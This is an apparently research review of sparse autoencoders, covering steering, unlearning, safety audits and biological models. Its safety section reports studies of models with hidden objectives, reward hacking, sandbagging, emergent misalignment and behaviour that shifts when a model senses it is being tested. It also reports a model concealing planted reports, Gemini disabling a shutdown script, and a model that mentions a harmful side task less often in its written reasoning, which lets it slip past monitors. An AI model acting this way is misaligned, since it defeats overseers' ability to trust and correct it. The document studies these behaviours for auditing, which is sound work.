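| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
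| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, beat SAEs at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents, so the steering result is not further evidence that linear probes outperform SAEs.

Using labels to choose latents raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that poor descriptions caused much of the original shortfall. Even then, the SAEs only matched a classifier that counts words. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions were partly responsible and that better ones might help. However, choosing latents by how well they detected the concept did not improve steering.

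Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a reason for the gap. Researchers had usually chosen latents by which inputs activated them, which turned out to reveal little about their effect on the output. Choosing latents by that effect instead closed most of the gap.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published descriptions with the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts. They matched latents to the tags those latents predicted best and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA score, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also screened latents for their effect on the output, but dropping that step made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with the view that firing patterns are a poor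 guide to a latent's effect on the output. The problem may have been the published descriptions instead.

Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that their rebuttal is only partial. AxBench started from a list of concepts and needed a latent for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept also starts from the concept and needs a latent for it. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new concepts may have been easier. But Jørgensen and Hansen point out that their latents brought the concept into the text almost as well as prompting did, which the old latents had not done.

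*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice for steering, and suggests adding others whose directions are similar to a trained probe's. This could improve steering, but it requires labels, which a user could also use to compute a difference in means.

SAEs still did worse in a direct comparison from 2026. In CLaS-Bench, a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a difference-in-means direction scored 84.5 in the raw activations and 42.3 in SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two scores came from different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Better selection has raised SAEs' very low scores on AxBench, but it has not overturned AxBench's finding that prompting works better.

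### Unlearning and deception

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to make small Gemma models forget biology relevant to weapons. They forced related latents to negative values whenever those latents fired. Doing this to a single latent could suppress some of the knowledge with few side effects, but suppressing several topics at once caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Kantamneni and colleagues call this one of only two earlier negative results they knew of on practical uses of SAEs.

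Later methods try to limit the damage. Dynamic SAE Guardrails intervenes only on inputs that seem to require it, while CRISP uses an SAE to guide permanent changes to the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not think such results establish a general advantage for SAEs, because the studies differ in what the model should forget, what it should retain and whether anyone tried to teach it the forgotten knowledge again.

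*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025, Apollo Research) tested linear probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B, in scenarios that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, so an SAE probe could score only slightly higher.

### Do better SAEs change the comparison?

SAEs might lose because current ones are poorly made. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probe performance was slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

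*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) identifies a more specific defect in how SAEs are scored. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain words. One direction can then account for as much as 99.9% of the variation in a layer, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. The paper's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside that direction.

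Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back. This reduced the error outside that direction by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. It also made the most important latents much more consistent between training runs in the affected models.

The remedy barely helped SAE probes. Delisle and Tan tested eight models on four tasks involving sentiment, emotion and news topics. With 20 latents, the remedy changed average accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points. Even with 100 latents from the repaired SAEs, the probes remained 0.9 to 3.5 points behind linear probes on the raw activations in all eight models.

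The defect is also unlikely to explain the earlier negative results. Most came from Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction is weaker, and Delisle and Tan found that it barely distorts the scores of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their own SAEs were fairly small and were trained on only five million word fragments from Wikipedia, so larger SAEs might narrow the remaining gap.

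## Have sparse autoencoders found anything useful in safety investigations?

SAEs have given researchers useful leads in several safety investigations, though in most of these cases a simpler method reached the same findings. In the tests described so far, researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect or steer. In a safety investigation, they may only suspect that training has taught a model something unintended and have to find out what it is. They can't train a linear probe at that stage because they don't know what to label. The question-mark latent that DeepMind came across in its own data was a small success in finding something unknown.

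### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used fine-tuning to give a model an objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and had four teams who did not know the objective try to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of doing what the developers wanted the score to reward. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams found it.

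Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Latents suit this tracing because researchers can run an SAE on any text. If a suspicious latent fires on the model's answers, researchers can look for training documents on which it also fires.

Semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording, was a strong alternative to the SAE. It needs the training data but not the model's activations. Marks has since called it a good baseline for the game and concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. So the SAE helped some teams, but a team with the training data could have made good progress without one. An outside auditor of a commercial model would rarely have either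 the training data or the activations.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated an unexplained behaviour called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Wang's team produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

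To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed the change in each latent's average activation:

Δᵢ = (average of zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of zᵢ before)

The researchers averaged this change over nine misaligned models and took the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most. A latent's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. They kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving no more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

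The strongest of the ten latents, which the team named the toxic persona latent, activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others track sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it answer like a comic villain, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes one kind of character more likely, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

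The toxic persona latent also worked as a warning sign. It rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

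Researchers could also control the behaviour without an SAE. At about the same time, Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Steering with the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from misaligned models made them behave better. Evidence of a persona also appeared in plain text. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after training on bad answers. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, so the SAE had more to add there. The OpenAI team reports making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but this is a judgement from experience rather than a measured comparison.

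The best evidence of real discovery comes from a version of the search in which the OpenAI team dropped the misalignment test and compared latents only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone who read descriptions of all 100 might have become suspicious before seeing any bad behaviour, whereas Soligo's method needs misaligned answers. But the team could only confirm that the latents mattered by steering towards a behaviour it already knew about. The team also notes that this was an easy case, with a short fine-tuning run and blatant misbehaviour.

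Later work has extended the method more than it has tested it on unknown problems. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning and found several that could realign a model steered towards them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes taking the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each domain, then choosing among them by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, deception or sarcasm. This selection makes sense for studying a known problem but could easily miss a new one.

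### SAEs in system cards

Anthropic has used SAEs to examine several models before release and reported the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Some of these audits used SAE latents alongside simpler steering vectors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025, but it often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. It might have behaved well partly because it had noticed. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares latents in an early and a late version of the model, much as OpenAI had done. Several of the ten latents whose activation rose most on the test scenarios were for fake or fictional content. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks cannot explain the rise there.

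They then tested the model on 100 scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, while steering it away from ten related latents and four contrastive vectors, one at a time. A contrastive vector is the difference between the activations for two opposing prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved and mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios. Steering away from any of the latents or contrastive vectors made such remarks less common. Misbehaviour rose to as much as 8–9% with some of them, but was 5% or less with most. Steering with ten randomly chosen latents produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

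Google DeepMind cites this case as one where SAEs did not beat steering vectors. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, credits the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Anthropic's results look more even. In longer audits, one SAE latent and one contrastive vector stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic also scaled the two kinds of vector differently, so small differences between them would mean little. But two contrasting sentences are far easier to produce than an SAE, and the SAE did not discover the problem, which the model had already mentioned in plain words.

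Anthropic used an SAE to explain an incident with Claude Opus 4.5. During a simulated web search, an automated auditor had given an early version of the model fake news reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model didn't mention the reports to the user and summarised the field of interpretability from memory. Anthropic found that a latent for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in outside text to hijack a model, fired on the fake reports. A latent for holding back one's true thoughts was also active. The researchers concluded that the model had taken the reports for an attack and represented its own silence as a kind of concealment.

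They also had the model continue the transcript, either as the user or as a document analysing the conversation. This method, which uses no activations, largely supported the same conclusion. Of 30 such analyses, 12 mentioned that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive. The SAE was more useful at the next stage, when the researchers tracked the same latents through a sample of training transcripts. The pattern appeared in some of them, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

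Steering was less informative for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5. In the automated audits, steering away from awareness of being tested increased misbehaviour modestly, but random latents had similar, though weaker, effects. Hua suggested in *Tim Hua's Shortform* steering at several layers instead of only the middle one. In February 2026, Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer, but only with contrastive vectors. To look for awareness of being tested that the model did not put into words, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in ordinary language. They still used SAE latents to study other behaviours in Opus 4.6.

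SAEs may be of more lasting use in monitoring. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts with unusually strong latent activations and found strategic manipulation and attempts to get around security. Anthropic has also monitored training without SAEs. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate them for worrying behaviour, which also uncovered a wide range of problems. How much an SAE adds depends on how many problems it catches that a model reading the transcripts would miss.

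### AuditBench and its success rates

A single investigation cannot show how often a tool helps. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

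An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
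| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Access to a helper model made a large difference to these tools, and without one the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. They might also do better with more support, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the SAE output to remove noise.

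SAEs did help in one case, where some models had learned to criticise AI regulation when specific laws came up. In one version, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With an SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 attempts. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with two of the tools with a helper model.

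In another case, the SAE's output contained relevant information that the agent didn't use. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Latents for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent or a human investigator might have followed up on the clue.

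AuditBench also used SAEs differently from OpenAI and from Anthropic's study of Sonnet 4.5. It showed the agent which latents were most active on 50 general prompts, without comparing them with latent activity in the model before fine-tuning. Many active latents have nothing to do with a hidden behaviour, and a comparison would remove most of them. The comparison might therefore have made the SAE more useful, at least for auditors who have both versions of the model.

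However, such comparisons, known as model diffing, don't necessarily need an SAE. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent simpler tools for comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AuditBench, reported a similar finding in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026).

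No tool, even among those that worked best overall, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models best resemble future ones, so the overall ranking may not hold for future models.

### Nanda's case for proxy tasks

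Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should judge methods by their results on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. The auditing game meets this definition, but lower reconstruction error does not. The team says it is still excited about SAE research that uses such tests.

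Proxy tasks can also mislead. The DeepMind researchers give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

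One commenter objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

Nanda still rates SAEs highly for discovery, but the cases above only partly support this view. Investigators got useful hypotheses from latents, but also from semantic search, written reasoning and well-chosen prompts. In the discussion with Marks, another participant questioned whether SAEs are better at producing hypotheses than methods that need less access to the model or no expensive training beforehand.

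The same participant still considers interpretability worthwhile, because black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, may not keep working as models change. Some evidence already supports this concern. In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. When Anthropic tested whether models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its written reasoning 74% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. If this decline continues, investigators will have more reason to look at activations, though they could use contrastive vectors and activation oracles as well as SAEs.

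## What have sparse autoencoders found in biological models?

SAEs have recovered much known biology from models of proteins, DNA and cells. They have also produced a few new hypotheses, most of which have not yet been tested experimentally.

Results fall into three grades. In the first, a latent fires where a database already records a concept, which shows that the model's activations carry that information. In the second, a latent points to something nobody had recorded, which gives biologists a hypothesis. In the third and highest, someone confirms such a hypothesis by experiment. Most published results are of the first grade, and biology has unusually many databases to compare latents against.

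### How a latent gets its label

Simon and Zou trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and 8 million parameters. They used activations from five million protein sequences and expanded the 320 numbers at each amino acid into 10,240 latents. To label the latents, they converted Swiss-Prot's annotations of 50,000 proteins into yes-or-no labels on each amino acid for 433 concepts, such as being part of a zinc finger or a binding site.

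They rescaled every latent so that its highest value was 1 and converted it to an on-off signal at five thresholds. For each pairing of a latent with a concept, they kept the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. A latent counted as a match for a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half. They needed the second test because the search makes about 22 million comparisons per layer, so some latents would score well by chance.

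One of the best matches is a latent with an F1 score of 0.998 for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which sit in the outer membrane of bacteria. Two similar latents score lower, at 0.793 and 0.611, because they also fire on other barrel-shaped proteins.

But the pass mark is lenient. Recall is counted by domain, so a latent that fires once in every domain has a recall of 1 and needs a precision of just over one third to pass, since 2 × ⅓ × 1 / (⅓ + 1) = 0.5. It could count as a match even if nearly two thirds of its firings fell outside the concept.

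In the 2024 preprint, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 latents and, again, 46 neurons. The lower number probably comes from the version that *Nature Methods* later published. Both counts exaggerate the contrast, because a layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons. The 2,309 latents are about 23% of all latents in the layer, and the 46 neurons are about 14% of its neurons. The latents matched 143 different concepts and the neurons only 15, which is better evidence that the SAE adds something, although having more units also gives more chances to match. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights before training the SAE, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

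Most latents have no Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou took a random sample of 1,200 latents, both labelled and unlabelled. For each one, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins on which the latent fired to different degrees, along with the proteins' database entries, and had it write a description of the latent. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other proteins. The median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72, and the correlation depended very little on how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot, so many of the unlabelled latents seem to track something consistent. It is less certain what they track, because Claude's input identified each protein, and a description that only named the right protein family might predict quite well.

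Simon and Zou also tested whether some latents affect the model's predictions. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine recurs at every third position, and three latents fire in the same pattern. Raising them at a single glycine made ESM-2 assign a higher probability to glycine three positions further on. Raising latents that fire on glycine in general changed only the prediction at the position where they were raised. The researchers chose this simple case because the effect is easy to measure, and they say that steering towards more complex biology remains difficult.

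### The missing Nudix label

Latent 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot had a Nudix label for all but one of the proteins on which the latent fired strongly. An F1 score counts the firing on that protein as a false alarm. But the sequence around it closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes, so Simon and Zou looked the protein up in InterPro, another database of protein families and motifs. Its entry there refers to a Nudix motif, so the label was apparently missing from Swiss-Prot. InterPro confirms only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, so the only evidence for its exact position is the latent's firing and the resemblance to labelled Nudix boxes.

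Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why the protein had no label. Biologists would normally use a program called BLAST to find similar sequences, then copy the annotation from a labelled relative. The reviewers wanted to know whether BLAST would have failed here, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated companion to Swiss-Prot, already had the label. They thought the latent would be especially useful if neither BLAST nor TrEMBL could supply the label.

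That seems right, and it limits what can be concluded from the Nudix case. The latent's activation revealed an error in one database, but another database already had the correct information. The case does show that apparent false alarms can be errors in the labels, so F1 scores somewhat understate how good the latents are. But the concept was already known, and the latent only identified it in one more protein.

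Latent 9047 comes closer to a new hypothesis. It fires on conserved positions in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these proteins, Swiss-Prot marks binding sites for magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule right next to the positions where the latent fires. Simon and Zou inferred that related proteins without such labels have binding sites in the corresponding places, but they say this would need further work to validate. The reviewers asked whether these proteins are also very similar in sequence, in which case BLAST might have led to the same inference.

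In a follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) examine which latents are dependable enough for annotating proteins. They say that identifying these latents at scale is still difficult. Their checks include matching latents against more than 20 annotation sources and using them to guide comparisons of local protein structure.

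### Latents for whole proteins

A latent that fires on single amino acids can locate a binding site, but some properties belong to the whole protein. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2's activations for individual amino acids and on activations that represent an entire protein. A typical SAE of this kind expands about 480 numbers into 20,000 latents, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. They also trained transcoders, a variant that follows how information changes from one layer to another.

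The researchers compared the whole-protein latents with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms for what genes and their products do. Many latents were closely associated with terms, and this was true at every level of specificity. Claude also wrote descriptions for latents of both kinds. Some latents corresponded to particular protein families, such as NAD kinases, and others to broader functions, such as the perception of smell and taste. According to MIT News, the latents most often encoded protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. The latents of every SAE and transcoder the team trained were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons.

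James Fraser, a biophysicist who took no part in the study, was impressed by the view it gave of the model but doubted its practical use, as Lius reports in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. Fraser worried that using one AI to interpret another, and then needing a third to interpret the result, makes it very hard to tell what the latents reveal. This applies more to Claude's descriptions than to the Gene Ontology matches, since Gene Ontology's terms existed before anyone trained an SAE. Gujral expects such models to yield new biology only once they are much more powerful.

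### A loss function for motifs

Proteins also contain short functional stretches called motifs. A motif might send the protein to a certain part of the cell or mark it for destruction. Motifs are laborious to find by experiment, and the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 of them in 2025. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) tried to adapt the SAE to find them.

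A standard SAE processes each amino acid separately, but a motif usually spans several. Hou and colleagues therefore added a loss term that encourages each amino acid to have similar latent activity to at least one neighbour within a small window, though not necessarily the one directly beside it. They trained this SAE, MotifAE, on the last layer of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2. It has 40,960 latents, of which about 46 are active at a time. For comparison, they also trained a standard SAE without the added term.

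For each of 270 known motifs, the researchers looked for the latent that best separated amino acids inside the motif from those outside it. The median AUROC was 0.88 for MotifAE and 0.80 for the standard SAE. MotifAE also scored higher in disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no stable shape, with 0.84 against 0.76. Picking the best of 40,960 latents for each motif inflates the scores, so the researchers left out motifs with fewer than 20 annotated amino acids. The difference between the two SAEs is more reliable than either score because the researchers searched both in the same way.

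Some of the matches are very specific. One latent tracks a motif where a particular enzyme attaches a phosphate group to the amino acid tyrosine, and it fires most strongly on that tyrosine. Another latent matched 17 different motifs, all at the tail end of the protein chain, so it can't be distinguishing between them. It fired in 96% of proteins with a known motif there and in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. A latent can have a high AUROC even if it has learned roughly where in a protein a motif tends to sit and little about what the motif does.

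MotifAE had 6,421 latents that fired in coherent stretches of a suitable length, many times the number of known motifs. These latents may well include undiscovered motifs, but they also include less interesting patterns, such as runs of a single repeated amino acid. Hou and colleagues derived a typical sequence pattern for each latent, and the latents that were better at finding a known motif had patterns closer to the database's definition of it. That supports the method, but finding out which of the unknown patterns do anything in a cell would take laboratory work.

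MotifAE's latents also correlate with experimental results on longer stretches of protein. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many mutations in a protein and measure the effect of each, which shows how much every position matters. Across 177 such datasets, the best latent's activity had a median rank correlation of 0.41 with the importance of each position, compared with 0.33 for the standard SAE. One latent alone reached 0.36. These correlations are moderate and are again for the best of many latents, but the experimental measurements do not depend on how curators drew motif boundaries.

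### Genome structure and prophages

The Evo 2 paper extends the approach to a DNA model and reports latents at several levels of organisation. Some mark the boundaries in animal and plant genes between exons, the coding parts, and introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Others resemble the short DNA patterns bound by transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. Some also follow the shape of the encoded protein, such as its helices, although Evo 2 trains only on DNA. *PairSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for models that predict how proteins fold together with other molecules, lists Evo 2 among the models in which SAEs have found interpretable latents.

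The researchers also used the gene-structure latents to identify exons and introns in woolly mammoth DNA, which was not in the training data. This shows that the latents work on an unfamiliar species, though mammoth genes differ little from those of living elephants.

The best-known latent fires on prophages in the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Spacers are not prophages, so the latent may represent viral origin more generally. It could also be responding to something else the two share, such as standing out from the surrounding DNA. The original evidence mostly shows where the latent fires in well-studied genomes, and later researchers have tested it on prophages more systematically.

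All of this biology was already known, but it is surprising how much of it a model can learn from raw sequence. Researchers can see this in the latents without guessing in advance what to look for.

### Pathways in single cells, but little regulation

For single-cell models, experimental data allows a harder test. Ihor Kendiukhov, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which gave more than 107,000 latents. To label a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether, in any of five databases, they shared a pathway, function or regulator more often than chance would predict. One latent's top genes, for example, included CDK1 and CDC20, which help drive cell division.

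In each layer of Geneformer, 45% to 59% of the latents matched at least one database entry, compared with 29% to 34% in scGPT. Geneformer's share was highest in the first layers, where latents tended to correspond to basic cell machinery such as DNA replication. It fell towards the middle layers and rose again around layers 10 and 11, where latents more often corresponded to whole-cell processes such as differentiation.

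This standard is easier to meet than Simon and Zou's because a latent needs to match only one of a great many possible entries. The paper also uses an even easier measure, association with at least one cell type, which 99% of latents in one layer of scGPT met.

The paper's claims about superposition also need some care because they add up the latents of 18 separate layers. The paper describes Geneformer as packing at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times. Each layer has about 4,600 latents, four times the number of dimensions, because Kendiukhov chose that dictionary size.

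The paper also reports that 99.8% of latents did not line up with the main axes along which the activations vary. It compared them with only the top 50 axes in each layer, so few latents could have matched. The paper takes this result to suggest that linear probes may substantially underestimate what a model has learned. I don't think that follows, since a linear probe can learn any direction in the activation, including that of any latent.

 

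Kendiukhov also tested whether the latents affect the models' predictions. In one layer of Geneformer, setting a well-annotated latent to zero typically disrupted predictions for the genes in its annotated set 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. For the most specific of the 50 latents tested, the ratio was 114.5. In scGPT the typical ratio was about 1, meaning the annotated genes were affected no more than the others. However, that test gave every gene the same activity level because Kendiukhov had not kept the real values, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT either way.

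These results don't show that the models represent regulation. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other or because a third controls both, and a model trained only to predict missing measurements can do well without distinguishing these cases. To test whether Geneformer represents regulation, Kendiukhov used data from CRISPR interference, which reduces the activity of one chosen gene in a living cell. The data covered 100 chosen genes, with 20 cells for each, and 48 of the genes encode transcription factors whose targets appear in TRRUST, a database of which factors regulate which genes. If Geneformer represents regulation, reducing the activity of a transcription factor's gene should change the latents associated with the factor's targets.

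Turning down a gene changed at least one SAE latent in 92 of the 100 cases. But the affected latents matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov's criterion for success was 30%.

The problem might have been the SAE, which was trained on a single cell line. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. With that SAE, 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three was among them, so the increase looks more like chance than a real improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself.

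That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond what the test showed. The second SAE had the same design as the first, which left about 18% of the variation in that layer unexplained. Information about regulation could be in what the SAE discards, much as the DeepMind team's SAEs seem to have lost information about harmful intent. A linear probe on the raw activations would have helped check this. The test was also demanding, because each gene changed only two or three latents on average and TRRUST lists only some of the true targets.

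However, other evidence is consistent with Kendiukhov's findings. An earlier companion study of the two models' attention weights, which control how information moves between genes, also found shared activity and no distinct signal of regulation. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) cites several benchmarks in which single-cell models did not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of such interventions.

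### From hypothesis to experiment

Some protein studies have used latents to propose changes that a laboratory could test. Hou and colleagues started with measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains and used part of this data to select 1,404 latents related to stability. On domains held out from the selection, predictions based on these latents had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. ESM-2 alone reached 0.43 across the full set, but without using any stability data, so much of the gain may come from the stability data. The researchers then used the latents to design domains meant to be more stable, but evaluated the designs only on a computer.

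*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports latents that fire on features, such as disulfide bonds, already known to make nanobodies (small antibody fragments) stable. Latents associated with a high melting temperature, the temperature at which a nanobody loses its shape, also fired on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The natural next step would be to change those amino acids and remeasure the melting temperature.

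Experimental data can also support the interpretation of a latent without confirming anything new. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* describes latents that match annotations such as "kinase domain". Proteins had lost more function in deep mutational scans when a mutation silenced such a latent at more positions. The SAE was not trained on those scans, so this is a real test of whether the latents track function. But the scans already existed and were not run to check a hypothesis that came from an SAE.

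| Study | Model | Known concepts recovered | New hypothesis proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2 | Swiss-Prot concepts | Binding sites in bacterial enzymes |
| Gujral and colleagues | ESM-2 | Protein families and functions | None |
| Hou and colleagues | ESM-2 | Motifs and domains | More stable domains |
| Evo 2 paper | Evo 2 | Gene structure, prophages | None |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer, scGPT | Pathways and functions | None |
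| Nanobody study | Fine-tuned protein model | Stabilising features | Further stabilising amino acids |
| Loss-of-function study | ESM-2 | Functional sites | None |

All seven studies recovered known concepts, and three proposed specific new hypotheses, but no experiment has confirmed any of those three hypotheses. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente announced an Alzheimer's biomarker found by interpreting a biological model. It is unclear whether the finding relied on an SAE, so it can't yet count as a success for SAEs.

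## Do they beat simpler methods in biology?

On proteins, SAE probes do about as well as linear probes on the same activations, though they did slightly better in one study that used few labels. On DNA, a single latent came close to a trained classifier at finding prophages, but older tools that look for known viral genes beat both. Several other studies compared an SAE with a method that used different information, so their scores don't show whether the SAE itself helped.

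### One latent against a trained classifier

*LAMBDA* tests Evo 2's prophage latent on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had located 386 prophages. It compares the latent with a small neural network that takes Evo 2's raw activations as input. The network's training data were fragments of 2,000 DNA letters, half from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and half from bacterial genomes without known phage DNA.

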